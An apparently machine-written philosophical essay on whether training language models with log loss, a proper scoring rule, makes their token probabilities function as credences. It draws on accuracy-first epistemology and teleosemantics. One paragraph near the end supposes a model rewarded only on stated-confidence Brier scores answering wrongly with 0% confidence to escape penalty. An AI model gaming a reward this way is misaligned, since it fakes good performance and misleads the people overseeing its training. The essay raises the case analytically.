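# Whether training on a proper scoring rule gives a model's probabilities the function of credences

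## Credences, proper scoring rules and how networks are trained

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. During training, an algorithm checks these probabilities against the word that did come next, computes a penalty, and adjusts the network to reduce the penalty on the same text. The usual penalty is log loss, a proper scoring rule. Philosophers also use proper scoring rules to measure how inaccurate a person's degrees of belief are. One programme, accuracy-first epistemology, derives the norms for degrees of belief from the value of accuracy.

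So training penalises a model by the formula that philosophers use to measure inaccuracy. Does that mean the model's probabilities are meant to be accurate, as degrees of belief are, or do they only make it good at predicting text?

### Credences and the rules that score them

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually written by philosophers as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is fairly sure of rain tomorrow might have a credence of 0.8 in rain. Credences can also conflict with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) gives the example of a person who believes more strongly that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number, even though every six is an even number. The standard requirement is that credences obey the laws of probability, which rule out this combination.

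Credences also link evidence to action. The philosopher Joyce, who helped found the accuracy-first programme, writes that evidence warrants differences in confidence and that these differences rationalise different choices. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish two views of what a credence is. Mentalists hold that it is a psychologically real state that helps cause behaviour, while behaviourists hold that it is a formal construct that a theorist derives from the pattern of an agent's preferences. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who ascribe credences to language models mean the mentalist kind, since the evidence they offer (a model's reports, or how often it repeats an answer) is not evidence about consistent choices.

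A scoring rule is a formula that gives a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known. Take a yes-or-no event, let $p$ be the stated probability that it happens, and let $y$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{log loss} = -y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p), \qquad \text{Brier score} = (p-y)^2 .$$

One of the two terms in log loss is always zero, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A forecaster who gives rain 0.9 has a log loss of 0.105 if it rains and 2.303 if it stays dry (with natural logarithms, as throughout). Her Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.81. The Brier score here can never exceed 1, while log loss has no upper limit and is infinite when something happens that was given a probability of zero.

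Meteorologists were the first to need such rules. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier set out in 1950 to find a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. The property he was after now has the name propriety. Write $S(p,q)$ for the expected penalty when the stated probability is $p$ and the true one is $q$. A rule is proper if

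$$S(q,q)\le S(p,q)\quad\text{for all } p \text{ and } q,$$

so that no report does better on average than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the same definition with the sign turned round, because they treat scores as rewards. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. Accuracy-first philosophers now mostly assume measures with this property, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* notes.

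### An event that happens seven times in ten

Suppose it rains on 70 per cent of days of a certain kind, and a forecaster must give the same probability of rain for all of them. Her expected penalty is 0.7 times the penalty on a wet day plus 0.3 times the penalty on a dry one. The table adds a third rule for comparison, the absolute difference between $p$ and $y$.

| Stated probability of rain | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
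|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, the expected log loss and Brier score are lowest when the forecaster reports 0.7. Absolute error is improper because its expected value, $0.7-0.4p$, keeps falling as the reported probability $p$ rises, and is lowest at certainty. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the linear score, which gives a forecaster a score equal to the probability she assigned to what happened (for a yes-or-no event, this is one minus the absolute error). They point out that it leads her to overstate the probability of the outcomes she thinks most likely. Training a network on such a rule would push its answers towards 0 or 1 on every question, so its output would no longer distinguish a 70 per cent event from a 95 per cent event.

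The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper. It is 1 if the outcome given the highest probability happens, and 0 otherwise. A forecaster whose credence in an event is 0.7 can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than 0.7, but reporting 0.51 or 0.99 would give the same expected score.

Strict propriety determines which report is best, but not which of two imperfect reports is better. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.05, and one forecaster puts it at 0.001 and another at 0.15. The first has the better expected Brier score (0.050 against 0.058), but the second has a much better expected log loss (0.249 against 0.346), because log loss heavily penalises the first forecaster each time the event occurs. Real networks are always imperfect,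 so "more accurate" has no single meaning for them until someone picks a rule.

### How a language model learns to predict text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The network first turns each token of the context into a list of numbers, its embedding. These lists then pass through a series of blocks, and each block revises them in the light of the other tokens, so that the numbers for "it" come to depend on what "it" refers to. From the output of the last block the network computes one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A final step, the softmax function, turns the logits $x_k$ into probabilities:

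$$p_k=\frac{e^{x_k}}{\sum_i e^{x_i}} .$$

The exponential makes every number positive and the division makes them sum to 1. (Users of a finished model can divide the logits by a "temperature" before this step, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. Keeling and Street give 1 as the typical value in training, and a temperature of 1 leaves the formula as it stands.)

Keeling and Street use the context "The cat sat on the". Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "mat", "chair" and "train", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the next word in the training text is "chair", the log loss is $-\log 0.245$, or about 1.41. The text itself provides the outcome, so nobody has to mark the sentence as true or false.

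Gradient descent then works out in which direction to change the network. For log loss after a softmax, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability, less 1 if that token is the one that occurred. In the example the slopes are 0.665 for "mat", $-0.755$ for "chair" and 0.090 for "train". The algorithm moves against the slope, so "chair" goes up and the other two go down. If it could move the logits directly by a tenth of these amounts, the probability of "chair" would rise from 0.245 to 0.271. In practice the logits depend on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its computations, of which a large model has hundreds of billions. The algorithm traces the slope back through the blocks to each weight $\theta$ and makes a small change, with step size $\eta$:

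$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} .$$

It then goes on to other text and repeats the procedure, over a corpus that can run to trillions of words.

Suppose again that "mat" follows this context in 70 per cent of cases. Averaged over all occurrences of the context, the push on the logit for "mat" is proportional to 0.7 minus the model's current probability for "mat". The push is upward when that probability is below 0.7, downward when it is above, and zero when it equals 0.7. In training, strict propriety takes the form of pushes that balance only when the model's probabilities match the frequencies.

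A network trained only through this stage is a base model. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it as good at continuing text in plausible ways but unreliable at following instructions or holding a conversation. To make a chatbot, developers train it further on examples of good replies and then on human rankings of its answers (preference tuning). This training does not use log loss on found text, so a claim about how that loss affects a base model may not hold for the chatbot.

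### Where the loss is lowest

Let $q$ be the distribution of next tokens in the text after a given context, and $p$ the distribution that the model gives. The expected log loss is $-\sum_k q_k\log p_k$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_k q_k\log q_k$ splits it in two:

$$-\sum_k q_k\log p_k \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_k q_k\log q_k}_{\text{entropy of the text}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}}_{\text{divergence of the model from it}} .$$

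The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is after that context. It does not contain $p$, so training on the same text cannot reduce it. The other term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the model's distribution equals that of the text and positive otherwise. In the rain example, the forecaster who says 0.9 has an expected log loss of 0.765, of which 0.611 is entropy and 0.154 is the extra loss from saying 0.9 instead of 0.7. Expected loss under other proper rules splits in the same way. For the Brier score the two parts are 0.21 and 0.04, and the second is the squared distance between 0.9 and 0.7.

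Waghmare and Ziegel state the general result for forecasts that depend on a context. A scoring rule is strictly proper if and only if its expected value, averaged over contexts, is lowest exactly when the forecast equals the conditional distribution of the outcome given the context. For a language model the outcome is the next token, so training reaches its optimum when the model gives each token a probability equal to how often it follows the context in the kind of writing that the corpus samples.

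This result describes the optimum, which a trained network can miss in several ways. The corpus is finite, and most long contexts occur in it once or never, so the network has to generalise from similar ones. The network may be unable to represent the exact distribution, or gradient descent may stop before reaching the best weights. The theorem also does not cover contexts that have no chance of occurring. The loss by itself does not constrain the network's answer to a prompt unlike anything in the corpus, so that answer is a by-product of how the network learned to handle the contexts in the corpus.

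### Three things in a model that might be credences

Token probabilities are the obvious candidates for a model's credences, since log loss applies to them directly. Researchers often give the model a sentence such as "Fincher directed Fight Club", ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability of "True" as the model's credence. A related method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Keeling and Street note that, for one-word answers and plain random sampling, the answer frequencies converge on the token probabilities, so the two methods measure the same thing. Both are open to doubt because they measure the probability of a piece of text, whereas a credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition.

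A credence might instead lie deeper in the network, in the activations, which are the numbers its blocks compute on the way to the logits. Keeling and Street cite experiments in which a probe, a small separate network, used these activations to predict whether a sentence was true and did better than chance. They add that a state could correlate with truth without being a degree of belief or anything like one. The scoring rule also affects activations only indirectly. No formula compares them with the facts, and gradient descent changes the weights that produce them only in so far as this lowers the loss on the next token.

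The last candidate is stated confidence, the "75%" that a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. In a base model these digits are text like any other. If the training text reads "I'm 75% sure", log loss penalises the model for giving those digits a low probability, and the penalty is the same whether the writer turned out to be right or wrong. Developers can change this. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence $c$, and trained it on the reward

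$$R=y-(c-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is a Brier score, and it sets the written number against the correctness of the answer, which the ordinary training loss never does.

The candidates can conflict within a single model. For the same statement, a model might give "True" a probability of 0.95, write "75%" when asked how confident it is, and have activations from which a probe predicts "false".

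### Being useful and having a function

Proper scoring rules are closely tied to how useful probabilities are for making decisions. Gneiting and Raftery, following Mark Schervish, consider people who must decide whether to take precautions against an event. Each person acts when the stated probability passes a threshold, which depends on how bad a needless precaution is compared with being caught unprepared. Under mild conditions, any proper score for a yes-or-no event amounts to a weighted total of these people's losses. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log loss gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which is why the forecast of 0.001 received such a large penalty. A low score therefore means that people with many different stakes could do well by relying on the stated probability.

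All of that can be true of a number that is not supposed to be accurate. Tree rings are an excellent guide to a tree's age, and historians rely on them, but if a drought year leaves no ring, the tree has not made a mistake. A thing's function, as I use the term here, is what it is supposed to do and can fail to do. If credences have the function of being accurate, then a credence of 0.9 in a falsehood falls short by a standard that applies to the credence itself, whether or not anyone relies on it. Keeling and Street draw a similar line between eliciting probabilities and measuring credences. An engineer who wants to flag unreliable answers needs the answers marked 80 per cent to be right 80 per cent of the time, and for that purpose it makes no difference whether the mark reflects a credence.

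The formula for a proper scoring rule does not settle whether a model's probabilities have the function of credences, though people cite it on both sides. Some argue that training on a proper scoring rule is training for accuracy, so the resulting probabilities must have accuracy as their function. But the inequality that defines propriety has two uses, both of which Waghmare and Ziegel describe. In a forecasting tournament, $q$ is what the forecaster already believes, and the rule gives her a reason to report it. In statistical estimation, $q$ is the distribution of the data, and the rule is used to fit a model to it. Training a language model is a case of estimation, which does not require a belief.

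The opposite argument, that a model does nothing but predict tokens because that is all it learned to do, is what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. It mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does, and it overlooks chatbots' later training. On the theories of representation they survey, an internal state gets its function from a history of selection or learning, or perhaps from a designer's intentions. That history includes both the loss and whatever the network had to compute to lower it.

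## What it can mean to say that credences aim at accuracy

Accuracy-first philosophers often say that credences aim at accuracy. "Aim" is a metaphor, and philosophers have used it for at least four different claims. Only some of these could be true of a network because of how developers trained it. The argument behind the programme depends on how we measure inaccuracy, but it doesn't require credences to have an aim. Joyce published the argument in 1998 and developed it further in 2009. Richard Pettigrew made it the foundation of a system of norms in *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016).

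### The dominance argument

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in a proposition A and also a credence of 0.6 in its negation. The laws of probability require the two to add up to 1, so her credences are incoherent. Her total inaccuracy is the sum of the two Brier scores. If A is true, it is

$$(1-0.6)^2+(0-0.6)^2=0.16+0.36=0.52 .$$

If A is false, the two terms swap and the total is still 0.52. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 has a total of 0.50 in both cases. So the first person can work out, without any evidence about A, that credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are closer to the truth than hers.

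The same repair works for any incoherent pair. Let $a$ be the credence in A, $b$ the credence in not-A, and $e=a+b-1$ the amount by which they exceed 1 (or fall short of it, if $e$ is negative). Take half of $e$ off each. If A is true, the new inaccuracy is

$$\left(1-a+\tfrac{e}{2}\right)^2+\left(b-\tfrac{e}{2}\right)^2=(1-a)^2+b^2-\tfrac{e^2}{2},$$

and the saving of $e^2/2$ is the same if A is false. In the example $e$ is 0.2 and the saving is 0.02.

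If a person's credences in A and not-A are coherent, no other pair is more accurate both when A is true and when A is false, because the Brier score is strictly proper. A person with credences of 0.7 in A and 0.3 in not-A expects every other pair to be less accurate than her own. If another pair were more accurate in both cases, she would have to expect it to be more accurate.

One set of credences dominates another if it is more accurate in every possible world. Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* states Joyce's rule, which forbids adopting dominated credences when at least one option is undominated. Joyce proved that, for a range of inaccuracy measures, every incoherent set of credences breaks this rule. An older argument for coherence uses bets. If credences fix the prices a person will pay, someone with credence 0.6 in both A and its negation will pay 60 cents for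 a ticket worth a dollar if A is true, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if A is false. She then spends $1.20 to collect $1, whether or not A is true. Carr notes that many philosophers think this gives only a practical reason to be coherent. The dominance argument is meant to give a reason that has nothing to do with money.

Which credences count as more accurate depends on how error is measured. In a race between three horses, credences of one third in each horse have a total absolute error of 4/3 whichever horse wins, while credences of zero in all three have a total of 1. By this measure, being certain that every horse will lose dominates an even division of confidence, although one of them has to win. Under the Brier score, which adds squared errors, the even division has the lower error (0.67, against 1 for the zeros).

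Softmax rules out this kind of incoherence among a language model's next-token probabilities for a single prompt, but not across prompts. A model could still give "True" a probability of 0.6 after a sentence and 0.6 after the sentence's negation.

Pettigrew applies the method to further norms. As Konek and Levinstein describe in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, he combines a measure of accuracy with various decision rules to derive norms for updating on evidence (conditionalization), matching credences to known chances (the Principal Principle) and dividing confidence evenly when there is no evidence either way.

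### Four claims behind one verb

The most modest claim is about value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* uses the name Credal Veritism for the view that any other virtue of a credence must derive from its accuracy. It may be good for credences to cohere, or to match the evidence, but only because of some connection with accuracy. Pettigrew holds this view, and Konek and Levinstein work within it. It lets us assess a person's credences from outside, whether or not that person is trying to do anything. Carr makes a similar point about the whole programme, which can consist of third-person evaluations and so does not require people to choose their credences. The only requirement for this claim to apply to a system is that the system has credences.

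A stronger claim is that accuracy is the standard of correctness that makes a state a credence. It is modeled on the slogan that belief aims at truth. Bernard Williams (1973), in *Deciding to Believe*, used the slogan to explain why people cannot just decide to believe something. Anyone who could do so regardless of truth could not regard the result as a belief. Peter Railton (1994), in *Truth, Reason, and the Regulation of Belief*, argued that an attitude is a belief only if its holder treats it as answerable to truth. David Velleman (2000), in *On the Aim of Belief*, argued that this aim separates believing from assuming and imagining, which also involve taking something to be true, but for other purposes.

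Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew extend the slogan to degrees of belief. In a passage that Carr quotes, they propose "Approximate the truth" as the counterpart of the norm "Try to believe truths". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* likewise places degrees of belief among the attitudes whose role is to represent how the world is. This extension needs a standard that comes in degrees, because a belief is true or false, while a credence can be nearer to or further from the truth. A credence can also fall short of that standard without anyone having made a mistake. For example, 0.5 is the sensible credence that a fair coin will land heads, even though it is bound to be some distance from the truth.

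Other philosophers mean that the thinker herself aims at accuracy. Joyce (1998, quoted by Carr) writes that a rational believer must aim at accurate partial beliefs by adjusting the strength of her opinions. Allan Gibbard more cautiously says only that it is as if she were choosing her credences with the pure aim of truth. A real aim can compete with other aims, as when a runner who aims to win slows down to spare her knee. But someone offered £100 to believe that the moon is made of cheese can't weigh the money against the truth and choose the money. Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Aims and Exclusivity*, discusses this difficulty for the teleological account, on which an aim is part of what makes a state a belief, and examines the reply that our belief formation does not exclude other considerations. Vermaire, in *Judgment's aimless heart*, argues from the structure of aimed activity that no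 aim of truth guides inference.

These objections are mainly about what people do when they reason, so they have less force against the idea that a person's belief-forming processes regulate her credences for accuracy, as the body regulates its temperature without anyone intending it. This version, which Velleman also allows for, requires a mechanism that responds to signs of inaccuracy by changing the credence. Someone who becomes less confident in her memory for names after getting several wrong has such a mechanism, whatever she was trying to do.

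Velleman adds that natural selection or education may have given such a mechanism the function of regulation for truth. The remaining claim is that accuracy is the selected-effect function of the processes that produce credences. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and David Papineau hold views of this kind about belief. On such a view, the processes exist because the accuracy of the states they produced in the past helped them, or the creatures that had them, do well. A process can have this function even if it now performs it badly.

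### What a training history could supply

Two networks could have identical weights even if gradient descent produced one and a random-number generator produced the other by coincidence. Both would give the same probabilities in reply to every prompt.

Credal Veritism has the same implication for both. If their states are credences, accuracy is what makes those states good, and otherwise the view doesn't apply to them. Training can make a network's probabilities more accurate, but it can't affect whether accuracy is what makes credences good.

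The networks also regulate for the same things, since any mechanism in one is in the other. Gradient descent regulated the trained network's probabilities from outside, and it normally stops before anyone uses the model. A finished network might still have learned to revise its probabilities sensibly as it reads further into a text. In that case training caused the mechanism, but the claim about regulation is true because of how the mechanism works now.

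A trained network and its accidental twin differ in selected-effect function, because only the trained network has a past in which some effects of its workings caused those workings to be kept or strengthened. How the claim that accuracy makes a state a credence applies to them depends on where the standard comes from. If it comes from a function that selection set up, the trained network might meet it, but its twin could not. If it requires a holder who treats the state as answerable to truth, as Railton thought belief does, then a training record is not enough.

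So anyone who thinks that training alone gives probabilities the function of credences needs the selected-effect reading, or a standard of correctness built on it. Training selects for a lower penalty on the next token on any account, but they also need a further argument that it selects for accuracy about propositions.

### Why a proper rule?

Gibbard (2008) asked in *Rational Credence and the Value of Truth* what a concern for truth commits a person to. Someone who always prefers a higher credence in a truth and a lower credence in a falsehood can still use almost any scoring rule. The Brier score, log loss and absolute error all reward movement towards the truth. But absolute error is improper, so if she uses it and is 0.7 confident of rain, by her own measure she ought to be certain of it.

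Nothing in the bare preference for truth rules this out, so in Gibbard's view that preference cannot explain why rational credences should come out best by their own lights. He looks for the explanation in what credences do for action. Gneiting and Raftery's link between proper scores and decisions about precautions already points that way, and for the Brier score the calculation is short. Suppose a person will have to decide whether to take precautions against an event, but does not yet know the stakes. A needless precaution will cost her $t$ and being caught unprepared will cost her $1-t$, where every value of $t$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She minimises her expected cost by taking precautions whenever her credence $p$ is above $t$. Averaged over the possible stakes, her cost is

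$$\int_p^1(1-t)\,dt=\frac{(1-p)^2}{2}\ \text{ if the event happens,}\qquad \int_0^p t\,dt=\frac{p^2}{2}\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

In both cases this is half her Brier score. Levinstein gives the general result that, under some natural assumptions, the loss a rational agent expects from acting on a credence is a proper scoring rule.

Joyce defends proper rules without appealing to action. In a passage that Carr quotes, he writes that if a person's credences require her to estimate that some other credences are better, she is in a probabilistic version of Moore's paradox, the oddity of believing "it is raining, but I don't believe it is". He also argues that any coherent credences could be the right ones for somebody, because a person might know that they match the chances. If she knows that the chance of rain is 0.7, a measure on which she should expect certainty to score best is a bad measure.

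That is a good reason to score credences with proper rules. But it relies on claims about evidence and self-undermining attitudes as well as closeness to the truth, so I think Gibbard's narrower point still holds that caring about truth does not by itself single out the Brier score or log loss. This weakens any argument about networks that starts from the fact that the same formula is used to score credences and to train networks. If proper rules suit credences because credences guide choices, that reason does not support using log loss in training unless something later uses the probabilities.

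### Credences that change the facts

The dominance argument takes for granted that the facts stay as they are whatever credences a person adopts. Hilary Greaves (2013), in *Epistemic Decision Theory*, described cases in which they do not. In one, Bob stands at the edge of a chasm and is about to jump. Confidence helps him: if his credence that he will get across is $x$, his chance of getting across is also $x$. His expected Brier score is then

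$$x(1-x)^2+(1-x)x^2=x(1-x).$$

Bob's inaccuracy is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and zero at a credence of 0 or 1, so he can guarantee himself perfect accuracy by being certain of either success or failure.

A stranger case involves what Greaves calls an epistemic bribe. Emily can plainly see a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is $x$, each of the ten will come out to play with a chance of $1-x/2$. If Emily is certain of what she sees, each chance is one half, so her best credence for each of the ten is 0.5, and her total Brier score is 2.5. If she can make herself certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out. She can be certain of that too, so her total is 1, all of it from her error about the child in front of her. When her credences about the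 ten match their chances, her expected total is $1+3x-1.5x^2$, which is lowest at $x=0$.

Log loss would rule out the full bribe, because it gives an infinite penalty to a credence of zero in a truth. But Emily can still lower her expected loss by taking a partial bribe. If her credence in the child before her is about 0.06 and her credences about the others match the resulting chances, her expected log loss is about 4.2, compared with 6.9 if she is certain that the child is there. Konek and Levinstein point out that for any measure of accuracy, someone could construct a case in which taking a bribe improves expected accuracy.

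It seems plainly irrational for Emily to deny what she sees. But if accuracy is the only basic value, it is unclear why she shouldn't accept a loss of accuracy on one proposition for a larger gain on ten others.

Carr uses a case like Bob's to argue that the dominance argument never reflected an aim of accuracy. A yoga student learns that her chance of managing a handstand will equal her confidence that she will manage it. In ordinary decision theory, we judge an option by what would happen if the person took it. By that test, certainty either way dominates a credence of 0.5, because it is sure to be perfectly accurate. Joyce's rule instead compares credences at every possible world, including worlds where nobody has them. A credence of 0.5 is not dominated under this rule, because certainty of success counts as highly inaccurate in a world where the student falls over, even though she would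 not have fallen if she had been certain.

In Carr's view, this leaves accuracy-first philosophers with a dilemma. They can use the ordinary decision rules, which express the aim of having accurate credences, but these rules sometimes recommend incoherent credences. Suppose the student will manage the handstand if and only if her credence that she will is at most 0.5. Her most accurate option is a credence of 0.5 that she will and 0 that she won't. This gives a total Brier score of 0.25, while the best coherent pair scores 0.50. Michael Caie, who introduced such cases, concludes that incoherent credences can be rational. The philosophers' other option is to keep Joyce's rule and the laws of probability, but stop explaining them by an aim of accuracy.

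Carr prefers the second course. Learning that her confidence will fix her chances gives the student no evidence for or against success, so it would be odd if it supported only certainty of success or certainty of failure. But anyone who takes this course has to explain why it matters how close a set of credences is to the truth in a world where no one holds those credences. Carr (2019) argues that the accuracy-first case for several norms depends on this non-consequentialist kind of decision theory.

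Even propriety may fail. In the handstand case, once the student accounts for the effects of her credence, every credence strictly between 0 and 1 looks worse to her than certainty, whichever measure she uses. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, argue that philosophers have conflated two projects under the name of epistemic decision theory, and that propriety cannot hold in that theory as they think we should understand it.

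### Fitting the world

Konek and Levinstein think that accuracy-first epistemologists can reject Emily's bribe. They start from an example of Elizabeth Anscombe's, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If he buys margarine and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in her record. Desires are like the list in that we act to make the world match them, while beliefs are like the record and ought to match the world.

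On this view, Emily's question conflates two evaluations. The first concerns the act of adopting a credence, which, like any other act, is good or bad because of its effects. If Emily cares only about accuracy, her best act is to take the bribe. The second concerns the state she ends up in, which is good to the extent that it fits the facts as they are. Once she has taken the bribe, she knows that there is a child in front of her and that all ten others will come out, so she must regard credences of 1 in all eleven propositions as more accurate than her own. (If she then adopted those credences, the children's chances would change and she would end up less accurate.) Konek and Levinstein hold that a person is epistemically irrational if she prefers some other state to her own, or ought to prefer it given her evidence. By this standard, Emily is irrational if she takes the bribe, but Bob is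 rational whatever his credence, because it always matches his chances.

They regard evaluating acts as a practical matter, even when accuracy is the only goal. Building the Large Hadron Collider may make our credences more accurate, and so may reading your sister's diary, but it isn't epistemically irrational to leave the diary unread.

Carr objected that these rules sometimes require people to pass up accuracy they could easily have. Konek and Levinstein accept that, and compare it with buying a present for your partner. You could buy socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks. This would probably match the gift to her wishes better than paying attention to what she likes, but it is the wrong way to get a match. Similarly, credences should become accurate by conforming to the world.

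I think this account convincingly explains why Emily should refuse, but it changes the original claim. Accuracy is still what makes a credence good, but being rational no longer means doing whatever produces the most accuracy. The account also allows situations with no rational option. Suppose Alice's boss will certainly promote her if her credence that he will is below one half, and certainly won't if it is one half or more. Whatever credence she has, she ought to prefer a different one. Konek and Levinstein accept this result and attribute it to the situation.

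The difference between fitting the world and changing it also matters for how developers train networks. Epistemic bribes cannot arise in ordinary training on text, because the text already exists when the network makes its prediction, so the network's probabilities cannot change what the next word is. But when a model is trained on its own answers, it produces the answer that its confidence is scored on. If developers rewarded it only for a low Brier score on its stated confidence, it could say that the capital of France is Berlin, give its confidence as 0%, and receive no penalty. The reward that Damani and colleagues used adds a point for a correct answer, so this response earns 0 while "Paris" with full confidence earns 1.

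## How selection and learning give an internal state a function

If training by itself gives a network's probabilities the function of credences, it must do so through the network's history, much as natural selection gave the heart the function of pumping blood. Teleosemantics is the attempt to explain how such a history can make a state inside an animal represent something. Most of this work concerns yes-or-no messages, such as "food there", and very little concerns degrees of belief.

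### Why a correlation cannot be mistaken

When a small, dark thing moves past a frog, the frog's visual system produces a burst of nerve activity that makes its tongue dart out. Flies cause this burst, and specks of dust sometimes do too. On the simple theory that a state means whatever causes it, the burst means "fly or speck of dust", and a frog that snaps at dust has made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that this theory counts the cause of every apparent error as one more thing the state correctly represents, which philosophers call the disjunction problem.

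Requiring a tighter correlation doesn't explain how a state can be in error. The philosopher Fred Dretske said that a state indicates a condition only if the condition holds and is certain to hold given the state. A burst without a fly therefore doesn't indicate a fly, so it can't be a false indication of one. Dretske concluded that a state represents a condition when it has the function of indicating that condition. A state can have this function and fail to perform it, so it can misrepresent the condition.

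Most teleosemantic theories take functions to be selected effects. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals to survive, so only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Karen Neander defined an organ's function as what earlier organs of its type did that added to their owners' fitness and led natural selection to favour the genes for that organ. A damaged pineal gland that cannot release melatonin still has the function of releasing it, because the function depends on what earlier glands did. Something can even have a function that it rarely performs. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, points out that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, even though fertilising eggs is their function.

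"Supposed to" here describes the history that gave a state its function, and it doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything. So even if credences turned out to have the function of being accurate, Pettigrew's norms for rational people would still need a further premise.

Papineau and Dretske hold that learning, as well as natural selection, can give an internal state a function. Justin Garson argues that selection occurs in the brain when it keeps some connections and loses others, even though it copies none of them. His proposal would make it easier to count gradient descent as selection, since gradient descent also changes a single network without making copies.

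### What the frog's burst is about

Millikan's account has a producer that sends a signal and a consumer that responds to it, and selection or learning has fitted them to work together. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that controls the tongue is the consumer. What the burst means depends on what the consumer is for and what had to be true when it succeeded in the usual way. Earlier mechanisms of this kind spread because they got food into frogs, and for the dart of the tongue to do that in the usual way, there had to be food where the tongue landed. So the burst means "frog food there, now", and a burst caused by dust is false.

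A signal can be false most of the time and still have this function. Papineau imagines monkeys whose eagle alarm is mostly set off by clouds and aeroplanes. A needless glance upwards does little harm, but missing an eagle can be fatal, so natural selection could favour an easily triggered alarm. It would also favour an easily triggered snap in frogs if each snap used one unit of energy and a fly supplied 20. Snapping would then gain energy on average whenever the chance of food was above 5 per cent, so the mechanism could spread even if nine bursts in ten were false.

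Neander explains what a state represents by the function of the system that produces it. On her account, a sensory system has the function of responding to certain things by going into a certain state, and the state represents those things. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It cannot respond to nutritional value, and selection could not have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestral frog had. So the burst of neural firing means "something small, dark and moving". It doesn't mean "light of a certain pattern on the retina", because responding to the light was only a means of responding to the object. A frog that snaps at a small, dark, moving plastic pellet has therefore not misrepresented anything. But if a frog with a damaged thalamus snaps at an experimenter's hand, its visual system has malfunctioned.

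Paul Pietroski imagined an animal, the kimu, to show what is odd about Millikan's approach. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. These kimu climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's account, the brain state means that there are no snorf around, because the absence of snorf is what made the climbing useful. Yet one of these kimu would run towards a red flag in a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts this result and replies that what a state represents need not be what causes it. Whoever is right, the benefit that keeps a mechanism in existence can be quite different from the feature it detects, and this could happen in a network's training too.

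Dretske thought that an innate mechanism might not determine a state's content. His example was a bacterium that uses tiny magnets to steer down into oxygen-free mud. Its history is consistent with the magnets having the function of indicating either the mud or magnetic north. In 1986 he proposed that only learning could determine the content. If a frog could learn to detect flies by sight, then by their buzz, then by any other cue, no fixed list would cover every cue its internal state might come to respond to. The state's function would therefore have to be to indicate the fly itself. Dretske later dropped learning as a general requirement, but he still held that a state needs it to acquire the kind of content that explains behaviour.

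In Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory, an outcome counts as a system's function if the system produces it from a range of inputs in a range of conditions, and if some process has stabilised it. That process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the organism's own survival. The review *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea* illustrates the last of these with earthworms, whose burrowing makes the soil better for earthworms. An internal state represents a condition if the state correlates with the condition and that correlation directly helps to explain how the system came to achieve the outcome. In his replies to critics of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea applies this to the frog. Frogs survived because there was a fly where the tongue landed. The fly's blackness didn't feed them, just as an object's volume doesn't tip a pair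 of scales, though volume usually goes with mass. He adds that a real frog probably uses such an early signal for several purposes, which would favour a content like "little black thing".

| Account | What the burst means | Is a burst caused by an inedible pellet an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food there, now | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Dretske (1986) | Nothing definite, because the frog did not learn it | No clear answer |
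| Shea | A fly, or perhaps a flying nutritious object | Yes |

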